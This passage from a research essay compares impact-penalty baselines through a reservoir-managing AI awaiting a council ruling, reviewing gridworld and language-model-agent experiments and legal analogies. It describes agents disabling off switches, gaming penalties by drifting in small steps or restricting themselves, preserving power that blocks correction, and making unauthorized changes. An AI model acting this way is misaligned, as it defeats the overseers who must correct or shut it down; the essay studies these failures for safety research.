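| 17 | 75 | 76 | 1 | 83 | 8 |
| 18 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 82 | 10 |
| 19 | 69 | 69 | 0 | 81 | 12 |
| 20 | 66 | 66 | 0 | 80 | 14 |

In week 17 the stepwise baseline starts with the gate at 4, so the AI incurs a penalty of β for the extra unit. In week 18 the baseline starts with the gate already at 5. Leaving the gate alone would release 5, the same amount the AI released, so it incurs no penalty. Over the twenty weeks the AI's penalties total 2β, one β for each increase. With the inaction counterfactual they total 65β, because the AI is penalized again each week for every unit still missing.

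### Why neither interference nor offsetting pays

If u_t is the outflow in week t, the difference between the imagined level and the actual one is

L_(t+1)^(t) − L_(t+1) = u_t − u_(t-1)

The inflow cancels out, as with the inaction counterfactual. If a farmer diverts a unit this week, the actual and imagined levels both fall by one and the AI incurs no penalty. If the AI stopped the farmer, the actual level would be one unit above the imagined one, and the AI would incur a penalty of β. Unlike the inaction counterfactual, the stepwise baseline carries no gap over from one week to the next, so the AI's earlier releases give it no reason to interfere later.

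For the same reason, the AI gains nothing by offsetting. In the conveyor-belt example, once the AI has taken the vase off the belt, the next comparison is with a world in which the vase is already off, so putting it back would count as a new departure. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the AI is penalized once for each transition, when it receives the reward for that transition.

Turner and colleagues also describe what each baseline assumes about the world. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived, and the inaction counterfactual assumes that it would have become so without the agent. The stepwise baseline assumes that the world keeps changing in response to what the agent does, and it is meant partly to allow for other people's reactions. That suits an ordinary season on the reservoir, when farmers adjust their planting to the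 water they get and a sudden return to last year's setting would hurt them. It doesn't suit a dispute very well. The users who complained in week 20 had asked the council to reverse the outflow of 5 and had not adjusted their plans to it.

### Harm that arrives later

The simple form of this baseline misses any harm that takes more than one step to occur. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at the latest step would not have saved it, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent is never penalized for it.

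The second increase at the reservoir works the same way. If the gate stays at 5 until week 30, the increase will have released 14 extra units, but the AI will have received a penalty for only one of them.

Turner and colleagues give an example that matters for any AI whose future is being decided. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. The penalty covers a single other goal, under which the agent earns 1 for every step it stays on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the formula compares this with waiting one step. But an agent that waited could still disable the switch at the second step and lose almost nothing, so the penalty is only 1. Comparing it with being shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 250 at the value of 0.996 used in their experiments.

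### Forecasting what happens next

Researchers fix this with *inaction rollouts*, which forecast what follows from a given state if the AI takes only the default action from then on. After each action, the AI makes two forecasts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and is penalized for the difference between them. The vase breaks in the forecast that starts with it falling, but is still on its shelf in the other. If the AI disables its off switch, it stays on in the forecast from the actual state and shuts down in the forecast from the baseline, so it now receives a large penalty.

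Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that harm arriving after that step still escapes, and take a weighted average over all later steps instead:

RV(s_t) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k V(s_(t+k)^(t))

V is whatever quantity the measure uses, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state. The term s_(t+k)^(t) is the state k steps from now if the agent does nothing in the meantime, and the sum runs over every k from 0 upward. The weights γ^k shrink as k grows, so later effects count for less but never drop out. The agent calculates RV for the actual state and for the baseline state and is penalized according to the difference.

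For the reservoir, one comparison ten weeks ahead is enough. When the AI raises the outflow in week 16, it forecasts 48 units in week 26 with the gate at 5 and 58 with the gate at 4. The 10-unit difference gives an immediate penalty of 10β instead of β, which is much closer to the real effect of the change.

The forecasts require a fairly modest model of the world. In a comment under the post she published as Vika, Krakovna noted that the model has to predict only what happens when the agent does nothing, not everything the agent might do. For a reservoir, that still means guessing how farmers will respond to a steady release. And if low water kills the fish in week 40, a comparison made in week 16 that covers only the next ten weeks will miss their deaths.

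### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show that the repair is incomplete. In their example, an agent must open the door to leave the house for the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, its rollout predicts that the vase will break, so the agent is penalized immediately, while the vase is still whole. Once outside, it can close the door or walk on. Doing nothing from this state leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase is now the default, and walking on adds no penalty. Closing the door would take an extra step and would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

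An agent that uses the inaction counterfactual as its baseline still compares the result with a house it never left, where the vase is whole. It closes the door because that is the only way to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline for that reason.

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna went further and said that the stepwise baseline would penalize the agent for closing the door. That depends on the deviation measure. Turner and colleagues penalize any change in what the agent could achieve, whether up or down. Under such a measure, saving the vase departs from the default and draws about the same penalty as breaking it would have. The *relative reachability* measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in their earlier paper counts only losses, so saving the vase would draw no penalty, though the agent would still have no reason to do it.

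### Ten weeks at the disputed setting

In week 20 the reservoir's AI is in the same position as the agent outside the open door. It has already received the penalty for the second increase, and the results of that increase are now what happens by default. The table shows the penalty it would receive for each gate setting if it made a single change in week 20 and then left the gate alone until the council decides.

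| Outflow from week 20 | Penalty without a forecast | Penalty with a ten-week forecast | Level in week 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | β | 10β | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 | β | 10β | 46 |
| 3 | 2β | 20β | 56 |

The AI incurs no penalty for keeping the disputed setting. The penalty for going back to the accepted outflow of 4 is the same as for raising the outflow again to 6. The forecasts were supposed to improve the baseline, but they make the penalty for going back ten times larger, because they correctly predict that it will leave ten more units in the reservoir by week 30. An AI rewarded for supplying water has even less reason to go back, since it would also lose ten units' worth of reward.

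The AI would get the benefit of having acted first, which the court refused Disney. The users' objection doesn't affect the calculation, which takes the same form even if half the valley is protesting against the outflow of 5.

A measure that counts only losses of water would not penalize a return to 4, because a lower outflow leaves more water in the reservoir. But the AI would gain nothing by returning, and would stay at 5 because of its reward. If the measure counted losses to water users instead, returning to 4 would be penalized again.

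Changing the default action works better. Suppose the operator defines doing nothing as releasing 4 units a week, the last instruction that people accepted. The imagined AI then releases 4 each week, whatever the gate was set to before. Staying at 5 incurs a penalty of β every week, or 10β over the whole wait, while going back to 4 incurs none. The AI also has no reason to cut the outflow below 4 to recover the water it has already released, because the baseline still starts from last week's actual level. However, to choose 4, the operator must decide which setting was the last uncontested one. The stepwise comparison doesn't determine this, and without that decision the disputed setting becomes the default.

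Even with its usual default, the baseline helps discourage new moves. If the operator returns the gate to 4 before starting the weekly comparison, the AI will incur a penalty for raising the outflow to 5 again.

### A long way in small steps

Suppose the operator allows the AI to make any adjustment that changes the level by no more than 0.1 units in the first week after it is made, instead of putting the gate back. The AI raises the outflow by 0.1 in week 20 and by another 0.1 in each of the next nine weeks. Each increase is within the limit, but by week 30 the gate is at 6 and the reservoir holds 30.5 units. If the increases continue, the reservoir will run dry in week 37.

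No single comparison would show this. If we add up the changes, all the intermediate settings cancel:

(u_20 − u_19) + (u_21 − u_20) + … + (u_29 − u_28) = u_29 − u_19

The right-hand side is 6 − 5, the full distance the gate has moved since the users objected. The AI calculates each term on the left and discards it, so it never adds them up.

When the penalty is proportional to the difference, splitting a change into smaller steps doesn't reduce the total penalty. Ten steps of 0.1 incur a total penalty of β, the same as one step of 1. With a squared difference, which designers often use to discourage large changes, the ten steps together incur only a tenth of the penalty for the single step. In either case, the penalty for the tenth step is no larger than for the first. If the reward for supplying a little more water outweighs the penalty once, it may well do so every week, however far the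 reservoir has moved from where it was when the dispute began. With the inaction counterfactual, the penalty would grow with the distance.

An AI could produce the same drift without scheming if it corrected the gate each week using a gauge with a slight bias. The operator could catch this by keeping a running total of all changes since a fixed date and limiting that total. But that means choosing a date, which the stepwise baseline had seemed to make unnecessary.

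### An agent that restricts its later self

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Others can exploit such an agent by getting it to give up reward for restrictions that do it no good.

His example is a robot on a grid that receives a reward for reaching a blue button. It also receives a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes, though it does not need to press that button. If the red button is n steps away, the ability to reach it has a value of γ^n, so every step toward or away from it adds a penalty. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps, starting seven steps from the red button, passing within three steps of it and ending seven steps away. The penalties add up to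 2(γ³ − γ⁷), which is about 0.50 if γ is 0.9. A 46-step detour stays farther from the red button, but the reward comes much later.

Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south for a certain number of turns. Until the block ends, the robot can't reach the red button, wherever it goes. It is penalized once for this loss of ability, by at most γ⁷, or about 0.48, and can then take the direct route without further penalties. So the robot is better off restricting itself, even though it was never going to go south and the block limits only what an imaginary version of itself could have done.

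The title of Armstrong's post names the inaction and initial-state baselines, and the opening says he will argue against the stepwise one, but his argument covers all three. His worked example uses the stepwise baseline, and a later passage extends it to the other two, under which the imaginary robot stays where it started. Switching between these baselines therefore doesn't remove the problem.

Two days later, in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong traced the inconsistency to the deviation measure, not to the weekly restart or its equivalent for the robot. The penalty depends on the best the agent *could* do, and the agent can change that by limiting its own actions. If the penalty depends only on states of the world, as one measured in units of water does, it is an ordinary reward and gives the agent no reason to limit itself. Armstrong adds that an agent can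 also limit itself by entering a state where some of its actions no longer work, even though its formal list of available actions is unchanged.

Most of the measures that researchers have proposed depend on what the agent could achieve. Suppose an operator penalized the reservoir's AI for any change in how soon it could empty the reservoir. Ordinary releases would then incur a penalty every week. The AI could avoid this by locking the flood gates until week 30. It would be penalized once for the lock and could then adjust the irrigation gate freely. The AI never meant to empty the reservoir, so it would lose nothing by locking the gates, but the town would have no protection if a flood came in week 25. The lock would also remove an option that the council might have wanted to use.

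One reader commented under Armstrong's first post that this behavior can be welcome. An agent that restricts itself might be giving up general power to gain more power of a narrow kind. A robot that gives up abilities nobody else needs could be an example. During a dispute, it would be safer to forbid the AI from disabling any control without permission.

### Delayed effects or offsetting

Krakovna, posting as Vika, argued that the open door illustrates a tradeoff. Because the stepwise baseline restarts the comparison at every step, it removes an agent's incentive for undesirable offsetting, but it also discourages the offsetting sometimes needed to prevent delayed harm, such as closing the door.

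Armstrong commented on the post that an AI would need to understand more about what its effects mean, since killing a pedestrian is terrible but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the AI a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, including the pigeon's flight. The deviation measure should then determine how much each effect matters, and it would penalize the pedestrian's death more because it eliminates more options. On this view, a better measure of harm would not be enough to fix the stepwise baseline. The reservoir's AI would leave the gate at 5 however heavily the measure weighted the lost water, because that loss appears in both of the worlds it compares.

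Krakovna also mentions a practical advantage of the stepwise baseline: one can calculate it from the previous state alone, while the inaction counterfactual requires knowing at least how much time has passed since the start. This may be convenient for an operator with poor records. But a reservoir at 66 units with its gate at 5 looks the same whether users agreed to the setting or objected to it, unless the state description includes the objection. If a dispute arises about what the AI did four weeks ago, the operator will need a record of that history, even though the stepwise baseline doesn't require one.

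She suggests a compromise for tasks that reward the agent only occasionally. The imagined inaction would restart only when the agent receives a reward. An agent that had just collected its reward for taking the vase off the belt would then have no reason to put it back. An agent on its way to the store would still have a reason to close the door, because it would be comparing the house with how it was before the door was opened. To catch delayed harm, the agent would also have to make forecasts at each restart and at the end of the task.

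If the reservoir AI earned a reward for each week's supply, it would restart its comparison every week, and the compromise would become the ordinary stepwise baseline again. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that restarting when a task is complete felt "a bit hacky". When she wrote the first paper, she thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better than the inaction counterfactual. By 2021 she no longer considered it the right choice, but she had no good answer for what should replace it.

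While an AI waits for a decision, its operator could tie the restart to people's acceptance of a change instead of to the AI's reward. At the reservoir, this means starting the imagined inaction in week 16, so the AI would again aim for 50 units in week 30. Small steps during the wait would add up in the comparison. If the council then approved the outflow of 5, the comparison would restart from that day's level, and the AI would have no reason to recover the water it had released while waiting.

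## What have experiments with these baselines shown?

Researchers have tested three of the four baselines, but apparently not the last uncontested state. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used gridworlds, simulated rooms of a few dozen squares where an agent moves one square at a time.

### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in 2019, when they revised their 2018 paper proposing relative reachability. They combined each of the three baselines with each of three deviation measures: unreachability of the baseline state, attainable utility under a set of other goals, and relative reachability. Relative reachability is the average, over all possible states, of how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. The researchers also tried variants of these measures, which differed in whether they counted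 only losses or any change, and in whether they measured how many steps it would take to reach a state or only whether it could be reached.

The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. It trained for 10,000 episodes, making fewer and fewer random moves over the first 9,000 and none after that. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They graded behavior with a performance score that the agent never saw, where 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 meant the failure the room was designed to reveal. For each penalty in each room, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best.

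Sushi is the restaurant example, in which the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. Vase is the example with the conveyor belt. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt and can then put it back at any time before the 20-step episode ends. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it aside. The agent loses 1 point per step, so it earns more by finishing sooner.

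These are the scores for relative reachability in the version that counts losses and the length of journeys:

| Room | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction counterfactual | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

Attainable utility also scored 0 on Sushi with the starting-state baseline. The stepwise baseline avoided both interference on Sushi and offsetting on Vase.

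An agent with no penalty did well in both of those rooms, so the penalties caused the failures. Tuning the penalty's weight couldn't fix the starting-state baseline's failure on Sushi, presumably because both routes earn the same reward, so even a tiny penalty decides between them. A penalty prevented damage only in Box, where the choice of baseline made no difference. Nothing in Box moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state and the inaction counterfactual are identical.

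On Sushi, unreachability was the only measure that didn't cause interference with the starting-state baseline, because its penalty was 1 on every route. The same insensitivity made it score 0 on Box with all three baselines. Pushing the box either way makes the baseline state unreachable, so the agent had no reason to choose the less damaging push.

The failure on Vase also depended on the measure. Of the eight variants tested with the inaction counterfactual, five put the vase back on the belt, one did so some of the time and two left it off. Those two counted only losses that the agent could never reverse. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off incurred no penalty to offset. The researchers therefore listed one of these two variants among their best combinations, alongside relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline.

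If later inflow can replace the reservoir's water, releasing it is reversible too. This measure would then keep the inaction counterfactual without giving the AI a reason to take back 14 units of water from users, but it would also have given the AI no reason to hold those units back in the first place.

### The off switch

In 2019, Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five rooms, using attainable utility and 30 randomly generated goals. Their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. The table shows which failures each baseline avoided.

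| Failure | Starting state | Inaction counterfactual | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Bumping into a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Avoided | Avoided |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Avoided | Failed | Avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Failed | Avoided | Avoided |

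Only the stepwise version passed every test. To pass the off-switch test, it also had to use inaction rollouts and count gains as well as losses. A version without the rollouts disabled the switch. So did a version that counted only losses, because staying on increases what an agent can achieve.

Of these tests, the off-switch test is the closest to the case of an AI whose future a council is deciding. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so a well-behaved agent fails the task. Krakovna and colleagues also ran this test. With the inaction counterfactual, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted both losses and gains. They reported no result for the stepwise baseline, because their method of calculating rollouts assumes an environment without chance and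 this one involves chance. They referred readers to the earlier test instead.

The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna's tests, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. In Turner's tests, the agent disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. The results may differ because Krakovna's team tuned the weight for each case, whereas Turner's team used 0.67 throughout.

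Krakovna and colleagues also warn that their result for the inaction counterfactual doesn't hold in another off-switch room, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. A result that depends on how the programmers represent a shutdown is a weak basis for predicting what the reservoir's AI would do when a council might replace it.

### A recommendation without a comparison

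In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction counterfactual over the stepwise baseline on the basis of a worked example, the open door. Their experiments that year compared agents with and without the inaction counterfactual, but didn't include a stepwise agent. None of the rooms tested for offsetting, the known weakness of the baseline they recommended. One room was again called Vase, but this time the vase stood on the shortest path to the goal.

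The experiments confirmed that a baseline can prevent interference. On Sushi, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the dish every time without a baseline and never with one. When the researchers replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network, the agent took the dish at a rate of 0.64 per episode without a baseline and 0.05 with one. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest room, which had three boxes that an agent could ruin on its way to three coins. An ordinary agent ruined all three boxes there, and the neural-network version ruined about one on average.

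### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had already introduced a harder test, a set of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The first agents trained in these worlds performed their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested agents on four SafeLife tasks. The agents earned reward for building patterns of gray cells or removing red ones, but not for sparing the green cells nearby. One agent had a stepwise attainable-utility penalty, another had a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state, and a third had none. Each trained for about five million steps. The figures below compare the stepwise agent with the unpenalized one.

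| Task | Stepwise agent: side effects | Stepwise agent: reward | Starting-state agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Somewhat higher | Few side effects, but less reward than the stepwise agent |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects than the stepwise agent, but less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than the stepwise agent, but less reward |
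| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, almost nothing changes without the agent, and the starting-state penalty protected the green cells well, doing better than the stepwise penalty in two of them. In the fourth, where devices keep producing yellow cells at random, the agent with the starting-state penalty moved erratically and usually accomplished nothing. This fits the view that the starting state is a reasonable baseline only when the agent is the main source of change. But the two penalties also used different deviation measures, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference. No agent used the inaction counterfactual as its baseline.

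The researchers did use it for grading, measuring side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. So they used one baseline to guide the agent and another to judge the results, an arrangement that would also suit the reservoir's council.

SafeLife has billions of possible states, and the stepwise agent learned its value estimates from experience instead of from a perfect simulator. The results were sensitive to the settings, though, and with a heavier penalty the agent stopped moving entirely. In the main comparison, the researchers also ran their tests in the same worlds the agents had trained in.

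### Tests on language-model agents

More recent work studies language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects the research on side effects to these agents and notes that researchers have mostly considered the agents' side effects when evaluating a finished system.

One such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent made a change that the user hadn't authorized. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was still 12.8 percent. The rate varied from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The worst results came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan when she had sent two with that subject. The models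 acted without asking in 38.8 percent of such cases, although their system instructions told them to ask.

The study identifies side effects by comparing each of the agent's changes with a list of changes the user had authorized, rather than by using any of the four baselines. A program makes this comparison and replays the agent's changes on the initial state to check whether the task was completed. Because the program reconstructs the final state from those changes alone, nothing else can alter the state, so the starting state and the inaction counterfactual would be the same.

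A list of authorized changes is more like the last accepted instruction than like any state of the world. It works as long as someone can write the list, but in the reservoir dispute one side would include an outflow of 5 and the other wouldn't. In the study, the list is empty for ambiguous requests, so the agent can always comply by changing nothing until the user answers. This rule is sensible for email, but the reservoir's AI would still be releasing water while it waited.

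*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is closer to the earlier research. In it, weaker overseers score each action a language-model agent might take against a cautious alternative available at the same moment, such as doing nothing, so the comparison is stepwise.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, also chose the stepwise baseline, but their agent is a small neural network in a seven-by-five grid. It has to reach a goal and can smash water vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. With no one trapped, agents trained only to reach the goal left about 4 percent of the vats intact, and adding a stepwise penalty for losses raised this to over 99 percent. When someone was trapped, an agent with that penalty rescued them in only 0.3 percent of episodes. Adding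 a reward for improving the other person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8 percent.

With the stepwise baseline, the person is trapped whether or not the agent acts, so leaving them there incurs no penalty. The water users have the same problem with an outflow of 5. This experiment doesn't show that another baseline would have done better, since the researchers didn't vary the baseline. The experiment also couldn't have revealed interference, because the trapped person never moves and nothing else in the room changes by itself.

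### How far the results carry over

Krakovna and colleagues call their rooms simplistic and present the results as a proof of concept. That is fair, because they built Sushi so that the agent would lose nothing by interfering, and Vase so that offsetting would be easy. The tests show that a baseline *can* produce these failures, but not how often it would in a system not designed to reveal them.

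The gridworld agents also had advantages that an operator would lack. In the 2019 comparisons, a perfect simulator calculated what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The 2020 gridworld study relaxed this requirement a little by estimating the effects of inaction from the agent's own experience, with similar results. Krakovna's team also chose the 2019 penalty weights using the hidden performance score. Someone choosing a weight for the reservoir would need to know which outcome is right, which is for the council to decide.

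Above all, none of these experiments includes a dispute. Nobody objects to the agent's earlier actions, no decision is pending, and there is no last uncontested state to return to. A 20-step episode has some time left after the vase is safe, but nobody else is making plans around what the agent does in that time.

### An experiment with a dispute in it

A simulated reservoir could supply what is missing. Researchers would randomly generate several hundred, with different capacities and weather, to avoid building a particular failure into each one. Simulated farmers would choose crops, divert water and adjust their plans to the supply. The AI would run the gate for some weeks and make changes of its own. At a random date, some users would object to one of those changes, and a council would decide after one, ten or thirty weeks. The council would rule for the users in a random half of the runs,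 so that an AI couldn't do well by guessing the ruling.

The agents would differ only in their baseline. One group would have no penalty, and each of the others would use one of the four candidates. The last uncontested state would need two versions, one for the water level and one for the gate setting. All the penalized agents would measure deviation in units of water, and the researchers would fix the penalty weight in advance, using runs without a dispute. A second round could repeat everything using attainable utility instead, to find out which results depend on the measure.

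A single performance score would take sides in the dispute, so the researchers should report several results separately:

- how much of the farmers' own use of the stream the AI prevented
- how far supply fell below the last accepted outflow
- how many weeks it took to carry out the council's decision, for each possible ruling

The last of these matters most for an AI that is supposed to leave the decision open. If a ruling for the users would take twenty weeks to carry out and a ruling against them would take one week, the AI has favored one side while it waited.

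For the reservoir in week 20, we can already calculate that if the AI cares only about its penalty, the level in week 30 should be 86 with the starting-state baseline, 78 with the last uncontested water level, 70 with the inaction counterfactual and 36 with the stepwise baseline. The experiment would show how much these levels change when the AI is also rewarded for supplying water, and when farmers respond to its actions. Adding an off switch and having the AI write a weekly report would show whether any baseline leads it to resist replacement or to influence the vote.

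Language-model agents would need a different version of the experiment, because operators usually give them instructions rather than a numerical penalty. For example, an agent could manage bookings for a shared building. Some tenants have objected to a rule the agent introduced, and a committee will meet in two weeks to consider it. Until then, other people would keep adding and canceling bookings. Some agents would receive a precise description of one baseline, and others would be told only to keep the status quo. Researchers could then see how the second group interprets "status quo", and whether that interpretation changes when the agent itself had proposed the disputed rule.

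## Could the AI keep options open instead of choosing a baseline?

Perhaps the AI doesn't need a status quo. If what matters is that the council can still carry out whatever it decides, the AI could choose the gate setting that leaves the largest number of rulings feasible in week 30.

If the AI tried to keep options open for the water alone, it would shut the gate, which is the same mistake it would make under the starting-state baseline. Water in the reservoir can still go to anyone, but nobody can recover it after a farmer has used it. The council could refill the reservoir by cutting later deliveries, but then later users would get less because earlier users got more. However, nobody can revive a crop that died for lack of water, so every gate setting removes some option that the council might have wanted.

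### Protecting the final ruling

Bray, a law professor, describes the preliminary injunction as a "hold in place" order that stops the parties from undermining remedies the court may need after trial. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (2026), Bray sets existing doctrine aside and asks what a judge needs to know to protect those remedies.

The judge first considers what harm could occur without an order. If a company is about to publish a rival's trade secret, a ban after the trial will be useless. The judge asks which remedy is at risk, how valuable it is and how likely the court is to need it. The judge then considers the damage that the order itself would do. On both sides, Bray counts only losses that the final judgment couldn't repair. Money can reduce these losses. If the defendant puts up a bond that covers the plaintiff's losses, the court may not need to issue an order.

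The third variable is learning. Judges can revise an interim order, so Bray wants them to issue more orders that expire after a set time, and to ask the parties which events would justify a change. A judge could also switch an order on and off and compare the results. At the reservoir, an official could have the AI return the gate to 4 for two weeks and then inspect the fields. If crops were failing, the official could allow 5 again, though that would use one extra unit of water a week.

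Bray also wants judges to rely less on predicting who will win. They would still use the prediction to estimate how likely the court is to need a remedy, but otherwise the applicant would only have to show that the case raises a serious question. This suits an AI that shouldn't forecast the council's decision.

But Bray's first two variables depend on what counts as inaction. A court is inactive when it issues no order and the parties do as they please. The AI controls the gate, and the users disagree about whether inaction means leaving it at 5 or never having moved it from 4. Bray advises judges to do nothing if the result would be "good enough" to preserve the court's options. If inaction means leaving the gate at 5, the disputed setting stays whenever it passes that test, even if returning to 4 would pass it too. Bray acknowledges in a footnote that there are "multiple baselines for assessing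 harm".

### How much each choice locks in

Brooks avoids this difficulty by comparing the two choices with each other. He also refuses to weigh harms, because he thinks judges who do so replace the law with their own policy views. In one of his examples, a federal judge blocked approval of a casino on tribal land after weighing one tribe's lost income against the risk of crime and another tribe's loss of authority over the land. A decision after trial would have depended on a treaty and some regulations. An AI that weighed orchards against fish for ten weeks would likewise be making policy nobody had asked it to make.

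Brooks would have the judge estimate how much of each choice nobody could reverse by the time of the final decision. Let Ω_A be the share of choice A's effects that will be irreversible by then, Ω_B the same for choice B, and p the probability that the court will finally choose A. The court should choose A for now if

p · Ω_B > (1 − p) · Ω_A

Suppose a prisoner facing execution raises a new argument against the death penalty, and the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she will eventually accept it. Postponing the execution for a year locks in some prison costs and a small risk of escape, which Brooks puts at 5 percent of the effects of never executing the prisoner. Going ahead locks in all the effects of execution. Multiplying the chance that each choice is wrong by the share of effects it locks in gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 for going ahead and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for postponing. The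 judge should therefore postpone the execution, even though she expects to rule against the prisoner.

For the reservoir, let A be going back to 4 and B be staying at 5. If the effects of both settings build up evenly over a forty-week season, the ten-week wait makes a quarter of either setting's effects irreversible. Ω_A and Ω_B then cancel out, leaving p > ½. Brooks thinks the court should simply decide who is right in such cases. He says the same about a homeowners' association that sued a resident for keeping a bear, since the neighbors' fear and the owner's enjoyment would both have built up steadily.

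Unlike a judge, the AI shouldn't act on its own view of who is right. It could set p at one half and choose whichever setting locks in less, but here that gives a tie, so it would need another reason to choose.

Now suppose going back to 4 would kill the orchard planted after the second increase, and this raises Ω_A to 80 percent while Ω_B stays at 25 percent. The AI should then go back only if the council is more than 76 percent likely to choose 4. But the 80 percent figure depends on how much the orchard counts compared with the water. Brooks concedes weighing different effects takes a value judgment, although he thinks a judge can make it without saying which side is right. The users might well disagree about how much water the orchard is worth, so the AI would still be making part of the council's decision.

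### An agent that learns its goal later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models a similar wait as a game between a person and an AI assistant. Both observe the state of the world, but only the person knows the true goal. The assistant knows which goals are possible and how likely each one is. It acts at every step, while the person does nothing until a random step and then reveals the whole goal. Until then, the assistant can't learn anything more about the goal or affect when the person reveals it. Afterward it pursues the true goal as well as it can, so the only open question is how it should act before the goal is revealed.

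The paper proves that the assistant's expected score has two parts:

(1 − γ) · E[ Σ γ^i · R̄(s_i) ] + E[ γ^(t+1) · POWER(s_t) ]

The sum runs from step 0 to step t, E means the expected value, and γ is the discount factor. R̄ is the average of the possible goals, weighted by their likelihood, so the first part rewards the assistant for doing what seems best on average while it waits. POWER(s_t) measures how well the assistant could do from state s_t onward, averaged over all the goals the person might reveal. Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver who has no passenger and waits within reach of many likely customers.

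If there is a fixed chance c of hearing the goal at each step, the assistant should act as though each state were worth

(1 − c) · R̄(s) + c · E[V*(s)]

where V* is the best total score it could achieve from that state once it knew the goal. For an expected wait of ten weeks, c is 0.1. The slower the council, the smaller c becomes and the less the assistant cares about keeping its options open. This makes sense for an assistant that wants the best total score, because it will live with its interim choice for longer. For a council that wants to find its options intact, it is the wrong way round.

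The formulas contain no baseline, so in this model an agent can wait sensibly without one. But it has to know how likely each goal is. If the reservoir's AI assumes that the council will choose either 4 or 5, it has no reason to preserve the option of filling the reservoir. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to specify. They tested whether an agent could use the stepwise attainable-utility penalty instead. An agent with the penalty did better than one without it on 78 percent of random later goals in one gridworld, but on only 49 percent in another.

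POWER also measures what the assistant could achieve, not what the person could. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent preserving its own power may stop people from correcting it. Their model leaves out this risk because it assumes that the person always speaks and the assistant always listens. In the reservoir case, the council might decide to return control of the gate to a human operator. An AI that managed the reservoir in a way only it understood could keep its own options open while making that decision very hard to carry out. Any measure of options should therefore include what the council could still do after someone else takes over the gate.

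### Rewarding future tasks

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use a similar idea to discourage side effects. Their agent expects to receive a second, unknown task in the same room after its current one, and nobody tidies up in between. If the agent breaks a vase now, it can't earn reward later for putting flowers in that vase.

To keep the method simple, each possible state of the room is the goal of one future task, and all are equally likely. At each step, the agent receives a bonus for the tasks it could still do. In a world without chance events, the bonus is

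β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^(N_i(s))

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps from state s to the task's goal, so a task counts for less the longer it would take. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets the weight of the bonus. The designer has to specify which future tasks are possible, but doesn't have to list every kind of damage.

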